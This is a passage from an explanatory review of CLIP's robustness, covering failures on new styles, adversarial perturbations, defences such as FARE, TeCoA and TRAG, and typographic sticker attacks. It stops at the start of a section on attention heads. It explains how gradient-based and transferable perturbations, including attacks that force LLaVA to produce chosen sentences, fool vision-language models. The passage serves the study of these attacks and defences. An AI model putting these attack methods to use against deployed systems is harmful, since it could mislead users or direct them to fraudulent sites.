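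Kempf and colleagues first considered the captions as a possible cause. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and the other half used neutral words such as "image". Captions that name the style encourage the model to separate doodles from other pictures, and the doodles' embeddings did form a separate cluster. When the researchers retrained the model with neutral captions only, the doodles' embeddings mixed with those of the other styles, but accuracy on the 15 test categories fell to 0.7%. Gal's argument would suggest that shared captions teach the model to ignore style. Here they brought the embeddings together, but that was not enough for the model to recognize the doodles.

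The researchers then examined how the network produces its embeddings. For each category and style, they traced a circuit, a connected set of the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and the earlier neurons that most influenced those. They compared, for example, the circuit for dog doodles with the circuits for dogs in other styles. On a measure of similarity between networks, doodle circuits scored 0.218 against those of other styles, while circuits of the other styles averaged 0.268 against each other. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with the other styles and had less similar activity in the middle layers.

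This suggests that the network processes doodles largely separately from other styles. Training on dog doodles can produce a circuit that works well for them, but that circuit doesn't help with lion doodles, because what the network has learned about lions is in circuits it barely uses for doodles. When the model does generalize, it shares more of its processing across styles. Training on several styles instead of photographs alone increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches.

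The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Doodles look very different from other pictures, which could cause both the separate circuits and the poor accuracy. To test whether sharing itself matters, researchers would have to force the network to reuse its circuits for doodles and see whether accuracy improved. The difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is also modest, given that the network fails almost completely on doodles but gets fair results on sketches.

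### Signs of robustness inside the network

If robust models have a recognisable internal structure, a user might be able to judge a model's robustness without its training data or shifted test images. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) looked for such a structure in 39 models. They compared robust CLIP models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and with the non-robust CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions.

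In many robust models, a few of the numbers in an image's embedding were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis. For an embedding with components $h_1,\dots,h_d$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$K=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The fourth power gives extreme values a very large weight. If the components follow a normal distribution, $K$ is about 3. If one of an embedding's 512 components is 20 times the typical size of the others, $K$ is about 100. The ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models had values close to 3, while many of the robust models had much higher values.

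High kurtosis is therefore some evidence that a model is robust, but low kurtosis is poor evidence that it is not. Most of the fine-tuned models kept a significant part of their robustness after losing their extreme components. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that training on large and varied datasets produces both the components and the robustness, and they do not claim that one causes the other. If they are right, high kurtosis might indicate little more than that a model was trained on a lot of data, and it would not show which styles were missing from that data.

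Representing many visual concepts does not guarantee that a model is robust. Crabbé and colleagues tested how many of 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower" or "swirly", they could detect from single directions in a model's embeddings. Robust CLIP models represented more of these concepts than ordinary classifiers did, but so did some of the non-robust ImageNet-Captions models. The larger number of concepts therefore seems to come from training with captions.

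### New combinations since 2025

Recent work has moved from new styles to new combinations more generally. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests whether large-scale training enables models to handle them. The researchers trained a small classifier on existing models' embeddings of some combinations of concepts, then tested it on others. Large models such as CLIP did best, but they generalized reliably only when the classifier had trained on a wide range of combinations. Training on many images therefore does not remove the need for variety in how their elements combine, which agrees with the results of Kempf and colleagues.

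*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines pairs of objects. It uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The researchers made images containing an ImageNet object and a second object, and asked CLIP to name the first. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the two words in the training captions, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. A correlation this high must describe averages over groups of images, since CLIP's answer to a single image is either right or wrong. The researchers did not retrain CLIP without particular pairs, so other differences between common and rare pairs may contribute to the gap. PMI still adds information to counts of single concepts, because two objects that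 are each common in the captions may rarely appear together.

Retraining a large model for every missing style or combination would be impractical. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead uses an "unlearning" technique to make a trained CLIP model forget certain domains, then tests the model on them. Researchers can therefore study models that few groups could afford to retrain. However, the forgetting may be incomplete, so a model that does well on a supposedly forgotten style might still have some knowledge of it.

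*MicroCLIP* (2026) applies CLIP's training method to microscope images. Ordinary web data hardly prepares a model for these images, and OpenAI's CLIP scores only 3.0% on the paper's standard test. MicroCLIP scores 98.5% on images like those in its training data. Its accuracy falls to 67.7% when a test image combines a cell structure and a cell type that it has seen separately but never together, and to 34.1% on entirely new cell types. MicroCLIP still does far better on new pairings than the general-purpose models in the comparison, the best of which scores 5.1%. But a developer who relied on the score for familiar images would expect fewer than two errors in a hundred on new pairings and would get about 32.

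## Adversarial images and adversarial training

The models in the retraining experiments failed on inputs that their training data did not cover, such as doodles of lions. CLIP can fail even on images of familiar subjects if they are adversarial, meaning that a computer search has altered them slightly to cause errors.

### The size limit

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use the standard definition. An image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $y$ is its correct label. An altered image $z$ is adversarial if the model gives it a label other than $y$ and

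$$|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }i$$

The difference $z-x$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far any single number can move.

Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which image files usually store on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit of 2/255 therefore lets each number change by up to two steps in either direction. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 could become 122, 62 and 202. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, changes of this size are invisible, but a person who looks closely might notice changes of 4/255.

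### Why gradients reveal harmful changes

A gradient measures how much an output changes when each input changes slightly. Networks learn by using gradients to adjust their weights, and the same calculation can show how each colour value in an image affects the answer. Let $s$ be the lead of the correct label, meaning its similarity to the image minus that of a wrong label. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

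$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. The lead falls most when every value moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that lowers it. The total fall is then $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Each term may be tiny, but the sum has a great many of them.

A 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values. In the earlier worked example, the dog label led the wolf label by 0.03. Changing every value by two steps would erase that lead if each step reduced it by an average of only about one ten-millionth.

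Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the values matter equally, random changes typically move the lead by only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 1/388, as much, which is less than 0.0001 in this example. The formula is an approximation because the gradient changes with the image, but it explains how a model can be robust to random noise and still be very vulnerable to a change computed for it.

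### Results without a defence

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. They asked it to describe everyday photographs from the COCO collection and measured how well its captions agreed with human-written ones, using a score called CIDEr that can exceed 100. With perturbations of at most 2/255, the score fell from 115.5 to 4.0, and accuracy on a set of questions about images fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. At 4/255, accuracy on the questions fell to zero. CLIP alone, used as a classifier, had an accuracy of 0.0% on 13 of 14 datasets and 0.1% on the other at 2/255.

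A perturbation can also make the model give an answer the attacker chose. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences unrelated to the images and tried to make LLaVA produce each one for 25 images. With perturbations of size 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded. A shorter search for perturbations succeeded much less often, so a model may seem robust only because the search was not thorough enough.

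All these tests assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on a different model, OpenFlamingo, which combines the same OpenAI image encoder with another language model. At 4/255, these perturbations lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. The weakness evidently lies largely in the shared encoder, so if a product is built on a public CLIP model, attackers can get a useful copy of part of it.

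### One perturbation for many models

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single fixed pattern that would cause errors when added to almost any image. They computed it using up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders and tested it on nine others. The pattern could change each color value by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255 (12/255), six times the limit in the main LLaVA test.

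They define the success rate as the share of the original score that a model loses:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

For example, an attack with a success rate of 63.4% would reduce a model's ImageNet accuracy from 75% to about 27%. The table shows how the success rate rose as Huang and colleagues used more encoders to compute the pattern. The classification and caption-search results are averages over the nine test encoders.

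| Task | 1 encoder | 16 encoders | 64 encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | 72.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Dishes of food | 49.9% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet | 31.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
| Average of eight classification datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO image | 42.3% | 63.7% | 71.8% |
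| LLaVA, describing COCO images | 9.4% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| BLIP-2 (another vision-language model), same task | 18.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% |

These results suggest that different encoders rely on some of the same visual features. Similar training data could be part of the reason, because four of the nine test encoders were trained on datasets also used for some of the 64. The other five came from OpenAI, whose private training data was not used for any of the 64. Even if the pattern succeeded every time on the first four, it would need to average at least 56% on OpenAI's models to produce the overall 75.6% success rate.

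The patterns also depend much more on what the encoders learned than on the photographs used to compute them. Many look like buildings mixed with meaningless letters, although CLIP models match them to unrelated things such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues computed the pattern on COCO photographs instead of ImageNet ones, the average success rate only fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. But encoders trained on satellite pictures produced patterns that looked like satellite pictures.

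Adversarial perturbations do not always carry over between related models. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, computed perturbations of 1/255 on one OpenAI CLIP model and tested them on another with a different image encoder. The second model kept most of its accuracy. The ViT-B/32 model lost at most 20% on several datasets.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well adversarial perturbations transfer between CLIP and an existing object detector built by fine-tuning it. Perturbations of 8/255 computed on the detector reduced its score from 24.0 to zero, but lowered CLIP's accuracy at matching images with captions only from 46.2% to 42.1%. Perturbations computed on CLIP reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, but the detector's score fell only to 20.3.

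These findings are compatible with X-Transfer. A search that uses one model mostly finds weaknesses specific to that model and its task, while a search that uses many models favours weaknesses the models share. The larger limit also lets the search consider more perturbations. A perfect success rate against one CLIP model is therefore weak evidence that the same images will fool another.

### Whether more training data helps

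Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered images visibly, for example with colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic styles, and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong. In a simple fit, ten times as much training data lowered this share by 3.2 percentage points.

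Larger datasets usually go with larger models, so the simple fit mixes the two effects. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both, they found

$$\text{errors caused (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}P$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $P$ is the number of parameters in the model. Ten times more data now accounts for less than half a point, and a tenfold larger model for 12.5 points. With only 36 models, the exact split is uncertain. The formula also averages over very different kinds of training, and when Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were nearly always more robust.

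Most CLIP models were more vulnerable than the amount of their training data would suggest. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million selected images without captions. The alterations turned only 10.3% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that web data is of lower quality. This is reasonable, but DINOv2's training method also differs from CLIP's.

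The study did not include perturbations computed from gradients, and other results suggest that large datasets offer little protection against them. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares a SigLIP model, trained on billions of Google's images, with OpenAI's CLIP model of the same type. Without an attack, SigLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of the images in a standard test, and CLIP did so for 82.6%. Under an attack at 2/255, the figures fell to 1.0% and 0.3%.

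Using a larger model doesn't prevent the collapse either. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two larger OpenCLIP models on ImageNet at 2/255, and all three scored 0.0%. But when every model scores close to zero, a test can hide real differences. One model might withstand perturbations of half a step while another does not, and neither comparison used a limit small enough to find out.

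### Training a more robust image encoder

Adversarial training is the most common defence. For each training image, the developer computes a perturbation that worsens the current model's output, adjusts the weights to reduce that effect, and repeats this as the model changes. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, apply adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels of ImageNet's training photographs. For an image with correct label $y$, the loss is

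$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{z}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k(z)/\tau}}\right]$$

where $z$ can be any image within the size limit, $s_k(z)$ is the similarity between $z$ and label $k$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is the probability of the correct label. Training raises this probability for the most harmful version of the image that the search can find.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues developed, does not need labels. Let $\phi_0(x)$ be the original encoder's embedding of an image, before the model scales it to length 1, and let $\phi$ be the encoder in training. The loss is

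$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{z}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The training loss pulls the embedding of each perturbed image toward the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The limit on perturbation size also allows an unchanged image, so if the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give clean images the same embeddings as the original encoder.

TeCoA does not train the encoder to preserve its original embeddings. It trains only on the distinctions between ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so it can weaken others, such as those between car models. Its loss also does not constrain the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. This is harmless for zero-shot classification but not for LLaVA, which was trained on the original encoder's unnormalized embeddings. FARE preserves both direction and length, so a developer can replace LLaVA's encoder with a FARE-trained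 one without retraining the rest of the model.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping the embeddings close keeps the similarities close. For any text with embedding $t$,

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),t)-\cos(\phi_0(x),t)\right|\le\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert$$

If training moves an embedding of length 10 by 0.1, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.02. That change could still reverse a close decision at CLIP's usual temperature, so the guarantee is useful only when training barely moves the embeddings.

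The table compares the original encoder with four robust versions. Classification accuracy is the average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the last three columns give LLaVA's caption scores on COCO.

| Image encoder (training limit) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
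| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it is about seven points more accurate than TeCoA with the same training limit. The two are similarly accurate under attack. FARE leads by 32.4% to 31.9% at 4/255, but that lead comes from a two-category medical dataset on which it scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% on attacked ones, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Without that dataset, both average about 31%.

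FARE is clearly better in LLaVA, as expected from its loss. None of the 150 attempts to make LLaVA produce a particular sentence with perturbations of up to 2/255 worked with any of the robust encoders. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP.

Reusing adversarial images computed against an undefended model can make a defence look far better than it is. When Schlarmann and colleagues reused images they had computed against the undefended LLaVA, a version with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 still scored above 115. When they computed new perturbations against this defended version, its score at 4/255 fell to 31.0.

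### Small changes to text

The text encoder has a similar weakness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the idea behind FARE to text and called their method LEAF. Text has no colour values to adjust slightly, so the size limit is the number of characters that an attacker can insert, delete or replace. If $f_0$ is the original text encoder, $f$ the one in training, and $T'$ any version of the text $T$ within the limit, the loss is

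$$L_{\text{text}}=\max_{T'}\lVert f(T')-f_0(T)\rVert^2$$

Changing one letter can also change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car". An encoder trained to treat those as the same word would lose a useful distinction. During training, LEAF therefore excludes changes that create a new English word. In an experiment without this rule, a FARE model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. The final model, trained with the rule, scored 72.6%.

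Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LEAF with the standard text encoder on classifying news articles. When one character was changed to cause an error, LEAF's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 44.5% for the standard encoder. On unchanged text, LEAF was only slightly less accurate, at 78.0% compared with 78.7%. Training on random single-character changes, without an adversarial search, achieved about half of the improvement on altered text.

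LEAF also helped with image search. With two characters changed in each query, the standard model's rate of ranking the right COCO image first fell from 49.1% to 30.7%, while LEAF's fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. A robust text encoder does not protect the image encoder. A model with LEAF's text encoder and a standard image encoder still scored 0.0% on attacked ImageNet images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter image and text together.

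### Defences from 2026

Cui and colleagues developed TRAG and compared it with six earlier defences on 16 datasets, including ImageNet. The table shows five of the seven methods, all applied to CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a perturbation limit of 2/255 in both training and testing. AGFT is another 2026 method from the same group.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
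| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% | – |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 4.1 hours |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 3.0 hours |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 6.2 hours |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 4.6 hours |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 4.1 hours |

TRAG is based on the fact that some changes to an embedding matter more than others. If training and an attack together move an image's embedding by $\Delta r$, its similarity to a text embedding $t$ changes by $t\cdot\Delta r$, so a movement at right angles to $t$ leaves the similarity unchanged. FARE penalises movement in all directions equally, so it also restricts harmless movements. AGFT trains the model to match the original CLIP's probabilities over a list of labels, which mainly preserves the distinctions between those labels.

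TRAG instead uses the penalty

$$\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

where the matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to directions in which meaning seems to vary. To estimate these directions, Cui and colleagues calculated how the text encoder's output would respond to slight changes in its input for each of ImageNet's 1,000 category names. The categories that best match the image count most. If $M_x$ weighted every direction equally, the penalty would become the ordinary squared distance, as in FARE.

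Measurements of the embeddings support this reasoning. TRAG moved the embeddings of clean images further from their original positions than FARE did (an average squared distance of 0.242, compared with 0.161), but under attack it kept more of the original model's correct answers (46.3%, compared with 39.7%).

The new weighting probably explains only a small part of TRAG's lead in the table. TRAG also includes TeCoA's loss. When Cui and colleagues combined that loss with a penalty that weights all directions equally, the model reached 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack, so the new weighting added less than one point to each. A larger encoder, ViT-L/14, made much more difference, raising TRAG to 70.8% on clean images and 49.5% under attack.

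LLaVA scored 73.5 on COCO captioning with the TRAG encoder under the stronger of two attacks, compared with 70.1 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues had reported 53.6 for FARE at the same attack limit. The two groups used different test procedures, which changed FARE's score by 16.5 points, far more than TRAG's 3.4-point lead. Scores from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking defences.

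Fu and colleagues found that images that fool one CLIP model often fail to fool another, so they trained a model to copy a second, undefended CLIP model's answers to images perturbed to fool the first. On its own, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of food from 75% to 61%. To limit the loss, they began with a slow warm-up phase and repeatedly mixed the weights from that phase back into the model. Cui and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

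### The costs of robustness

Even TRAG lowers accuracy on clean images by six points on average, and the drop is much larger on some datasets. Accuracy falls from 83.5% to 62.8% on food photographs and from 43.7% to 22.8% on satellite images. With FARE and the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy on satellite images also falls, from 62.6% to 25.4%. This is possibly because all these methods fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet, which has hardly any pictures of this kind. FARE's loss function can only preserve the embeddings of images it trains on, so its effect on very different images is hard to predict.

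Robust encoders also make LLaVA less reliable at judging which objects are in an ordinary picture. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which penalises both wrongly reported and missed objects. The score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255.

The protection is also partial. TRAG's accuracy under attack is only 35.1% with the smaller encoder. A model trained on changes up to one size limit loses much of its protection against larger ones. Doubling the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 cut the accuracy of the FARE model trained at 2/255 from 43.1% to 20.5%. Training at 4/255 helps at that size but lowers accuracy on clean images by another six points. Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training protects poorly against other kinds of change, such as a small patch that replaces part of the picture.

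A more serious objection is that robust models may become worse at handling difficult images that nobody has perturbed. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including six FARE and TeCoA models. The robust models scored lower than standard CLIP on both the unedited photographs of ImageNet-A (34.17%) and photographs of objects with misleading labels attached (31.6%). SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall.

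Jia and colleagues compared six robust models with three from OpenAI, so differences in model size may contribute to the gap. Schlarmann and colleagues controlled for size by starting every model from the same ViT-L/14. The original model scored 87.9% on ImageNet-R's renditions, compared with 85.5% for FARE trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 74.3% for TeCoA trained with a limit of 4/255. The same FARE model matched the original on sketches. Adversarial training can harm performance under natural shift, but the harm depends heavily on the method and the perturbation limit.

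In the same audit, standard CLIP scored only 38.25% on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. Jia and colleagues used an automatic search to find descriptions for the image generator that led to errors, such as ones with green dogs, clothes and fog. Since they chose descriptions that caused errors, the score doesn't show how often CLIP would fail on foggy photographs or on dogs in clothes.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

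An attacked accuracy of 0% means the search found at least one harmful change for nearly every photograph. It does not measure how common such changes are among the small changes that could happen by accident. Cameras and image compression do not normally shift an image's 150,528 colour values in the directions that most reduce the correct label's lead. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 kept more than half its accuracy on the visibly damaged images of ImageNet-C, but similar models get almost nothing right after an invisible change chosen by search.

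A model's accuracy under adversarial attack is a poor estimate of its error rate in ordinary use, and improving that accuracy may not reduce ordinary errors. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' findings on earlier classifiers. For CLIP, the audit and the losses on satellite images suggest that making a model more resistant to attack can even reduce its ordinary accuracy.

Worst-case results matter when someone benefits from the error. Schlarmann and colleagues give the example of altered web images that make an AI system show users false information or direct them to fraudulent sites. Harmful changes are rare, but that offers no protection when an attacker can search for one.

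If an attacker has the weights of an undefended CLIP model, an attack at 2/255 will reduce its accuracy to close to zero on nearly any task. The damage is much harder to predict if the attacker has only other models to work with. For example, the same X-Transfer pattern removed 97.8% of the test encoders' average accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's accuracy on a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people.

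## Words written inside the image

Anyone with a pen and paper can make CLIP fail, without the computer search that adversarial perturbations require. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), published two months after CLIP's release, showed that CLIP can classify a picture by the text in it instead of the object. In the best-known example (described by Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter), CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but chose "iPod" with near certainty after the researchers taped on a piece of paper with that word. In another example, a string of dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

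### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues found these attacks while studying single neurons in one of CLIP's ResNet image encoders. Some neurons responded to the same idea in several forms. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers called these multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to both photographs of a famous person and that person's written name. The piggy-bank attack used a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

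CLIP's training rewards relying on written words, because many web pictures contain them, on book covers, shop signs and packaging, and the captions often repeat them. If a batch includes a picture of a gardening book, the title on the cover may be enough to pick out the right caption from 32,768. Very few training pictures show an apple labelled "iPod" with a caption about an apple, so the model gets little training in when to ignore the writing.

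### Stickers compared with pixel changes

*Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021) measured how much CLIP relies on writing in images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 original test images correctly. When Fort pasted a handwritten sticker with the correct category name onto each image, CLIP got all 10,000 right. Stickers with a wrong name usually changed CLIP's answer to that name.

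Stickers naming the correct category did not protect CLIP against adversarial perturbations, which could still change the answer to any other category. In one example, a sticker made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and a perturbation then changed the answer to "automobile" with 98% confidence. The confidence was still 96% when Fort left the sticker's pixels unchanged. When only the sticker's pixels could change, the attack often failed, perhaps because the sticker covers a small area. Fort could also counter a perturbation with another sticker, then counter that sticker with another perturbation. A perturbation is the stronger attack, but finding one requires a model's weights or many queries to a model, whereas a sticker requires neither.

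### Whether CLIP really mistakes the apple for an iPod

Shah objected to saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", but CLIP has to complete the caption with a single category name, so it might represent both and have no way to show this. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with a link to informal tests in which better prompts made such errors much less common. Shah accepted these as evidence that CLIP does register the apple with a piece of paper on it.

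That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a label such as "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod" contains both words and could score highest just by matching both parts of the picture. A stricter test would also offer "an iPod with a piece of paper saying apple". A user would also need to know about the paper already to write the correct label.

### SCAM

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a much larger scale. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The resulting 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words. The researchers also made two edited versions of each photograph: a clean one, with the writing covered in the note's colour, and one with the same word typed on the note.

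Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Guessing would score 50%, so a score below 50% means the model usually chose the word. The table shows some of the 99 contrastive image-text models in the study.

| Image encoder | Training data | Clean | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
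| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Across all 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. These results rule out the simplest version of Shah's objection, that the errors come from using bare category names. Westerhoff and colleagues instead averaged each label over dozens of fuller prompts, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a blurry photo of a clock". But none of the prompts mentioned the note, so the experiment does not test whether CLIP also represents the object.

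The two-label test makes the attack as easy as possible, because the written word is always one of the options. A note reading "taxi" would have less effect in a photo app whose categories didn't include that word. Larger notes caused more errors.

Unusually, this failure is fairly predictable for individual photographs. Among models with at least 90% accuracy on clean photographs, the handwritten word caused an error on 359 photographs on average, and the typed word also caused an error on 341 of these (95%). The typed word caused errors on another 154 photographs where the handwritten word did not. So if a typed word doesn't cause a model to make an error on a photograph, the same word in handwriting probably won't either.

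### Model size and training data

Larger contrastive models were not noticeably safer. Westerhoff and colleagues found that encoders with smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 was an exception to this pattern. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% at its standard image size to 85.7% at the largest, even though larger images should also make letters clearer.

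Training makes more difference. The next table shows four models trained on CommonPool, the raw web collection from which DataComp was selected.

| Image encoder | Pairs processed in training | Clean | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 13 million | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.3 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
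| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |

The two models with the least training are not affected, presumably because they have not learned to read. The encoder also changes between rows, but the same pattern appears when a single encoder, ViT-B/32, is trained on DataComp. After processing 128 million pairs, it scored 89.8% on clean photographs and 90.6% on photographs with handwritten words. After 13 billion pairs, the scores were 98.9% and 79.3%.

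The study's models processed different amounts of data, which complicates its comparison of training datasets. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool scored 88.7% with handwritten words, and one trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%, but the LAION model had processed about 27 times as many pairs. Two CommonPool models that each processed about 1.3 billion pairs allow a fairer comparison. The one trained on unfiltered data scored 88.7%, and the one trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored as good matches got 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering with CLIP passes on its weakness. This makes sense if CLIP gives high scores to pairs whose captions repeat the words in the picture, because the filter would then keep more of the pairs that teach a model to read.

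### Larger models that use a CLIP encoder

Westerhoff and colleagues gave large vision-language models the same choice by asking which of the two things the image depicts.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
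| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The question asks what the image shows, so choosing the written word is more clearly a mistake here than it is for CLIP. Adding a warning not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

All three LLaVA models use the larger-image version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their encoder. That model scored only 33.9% by itself, but the largest LLaVA reached 84.9% with it, so the encoder's output must usually contain enough information to identify the object. This is better evidence for Shah's view than the prompt tests. Part of CLIP's failure seems to arise when it compresses the picture into one embedding and compares it with two short labels.

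Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the smaller LLaVA models inherit the weakness from their encoder. To test this, they trained a 7B LLaVA-1.5 with a ViT-L/14 that scores 74.8% alone. The new model scored 45.5% with handwritten words, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also did worse on clean photographs (89.7%, compared with 97.2%), so the new encoder may have been a poor fit for a training procedure designed around the old one. Using an encoder that resists written words therefore does not guarantee that the vision-language model will resist them.

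### Disabling the attention heads that carry text

In a Vision Transformer, an extra vector called the class token collects information from the image patches and becomes the image embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which control how much information the class token takes from each patch. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that pass information about written words to the class token.

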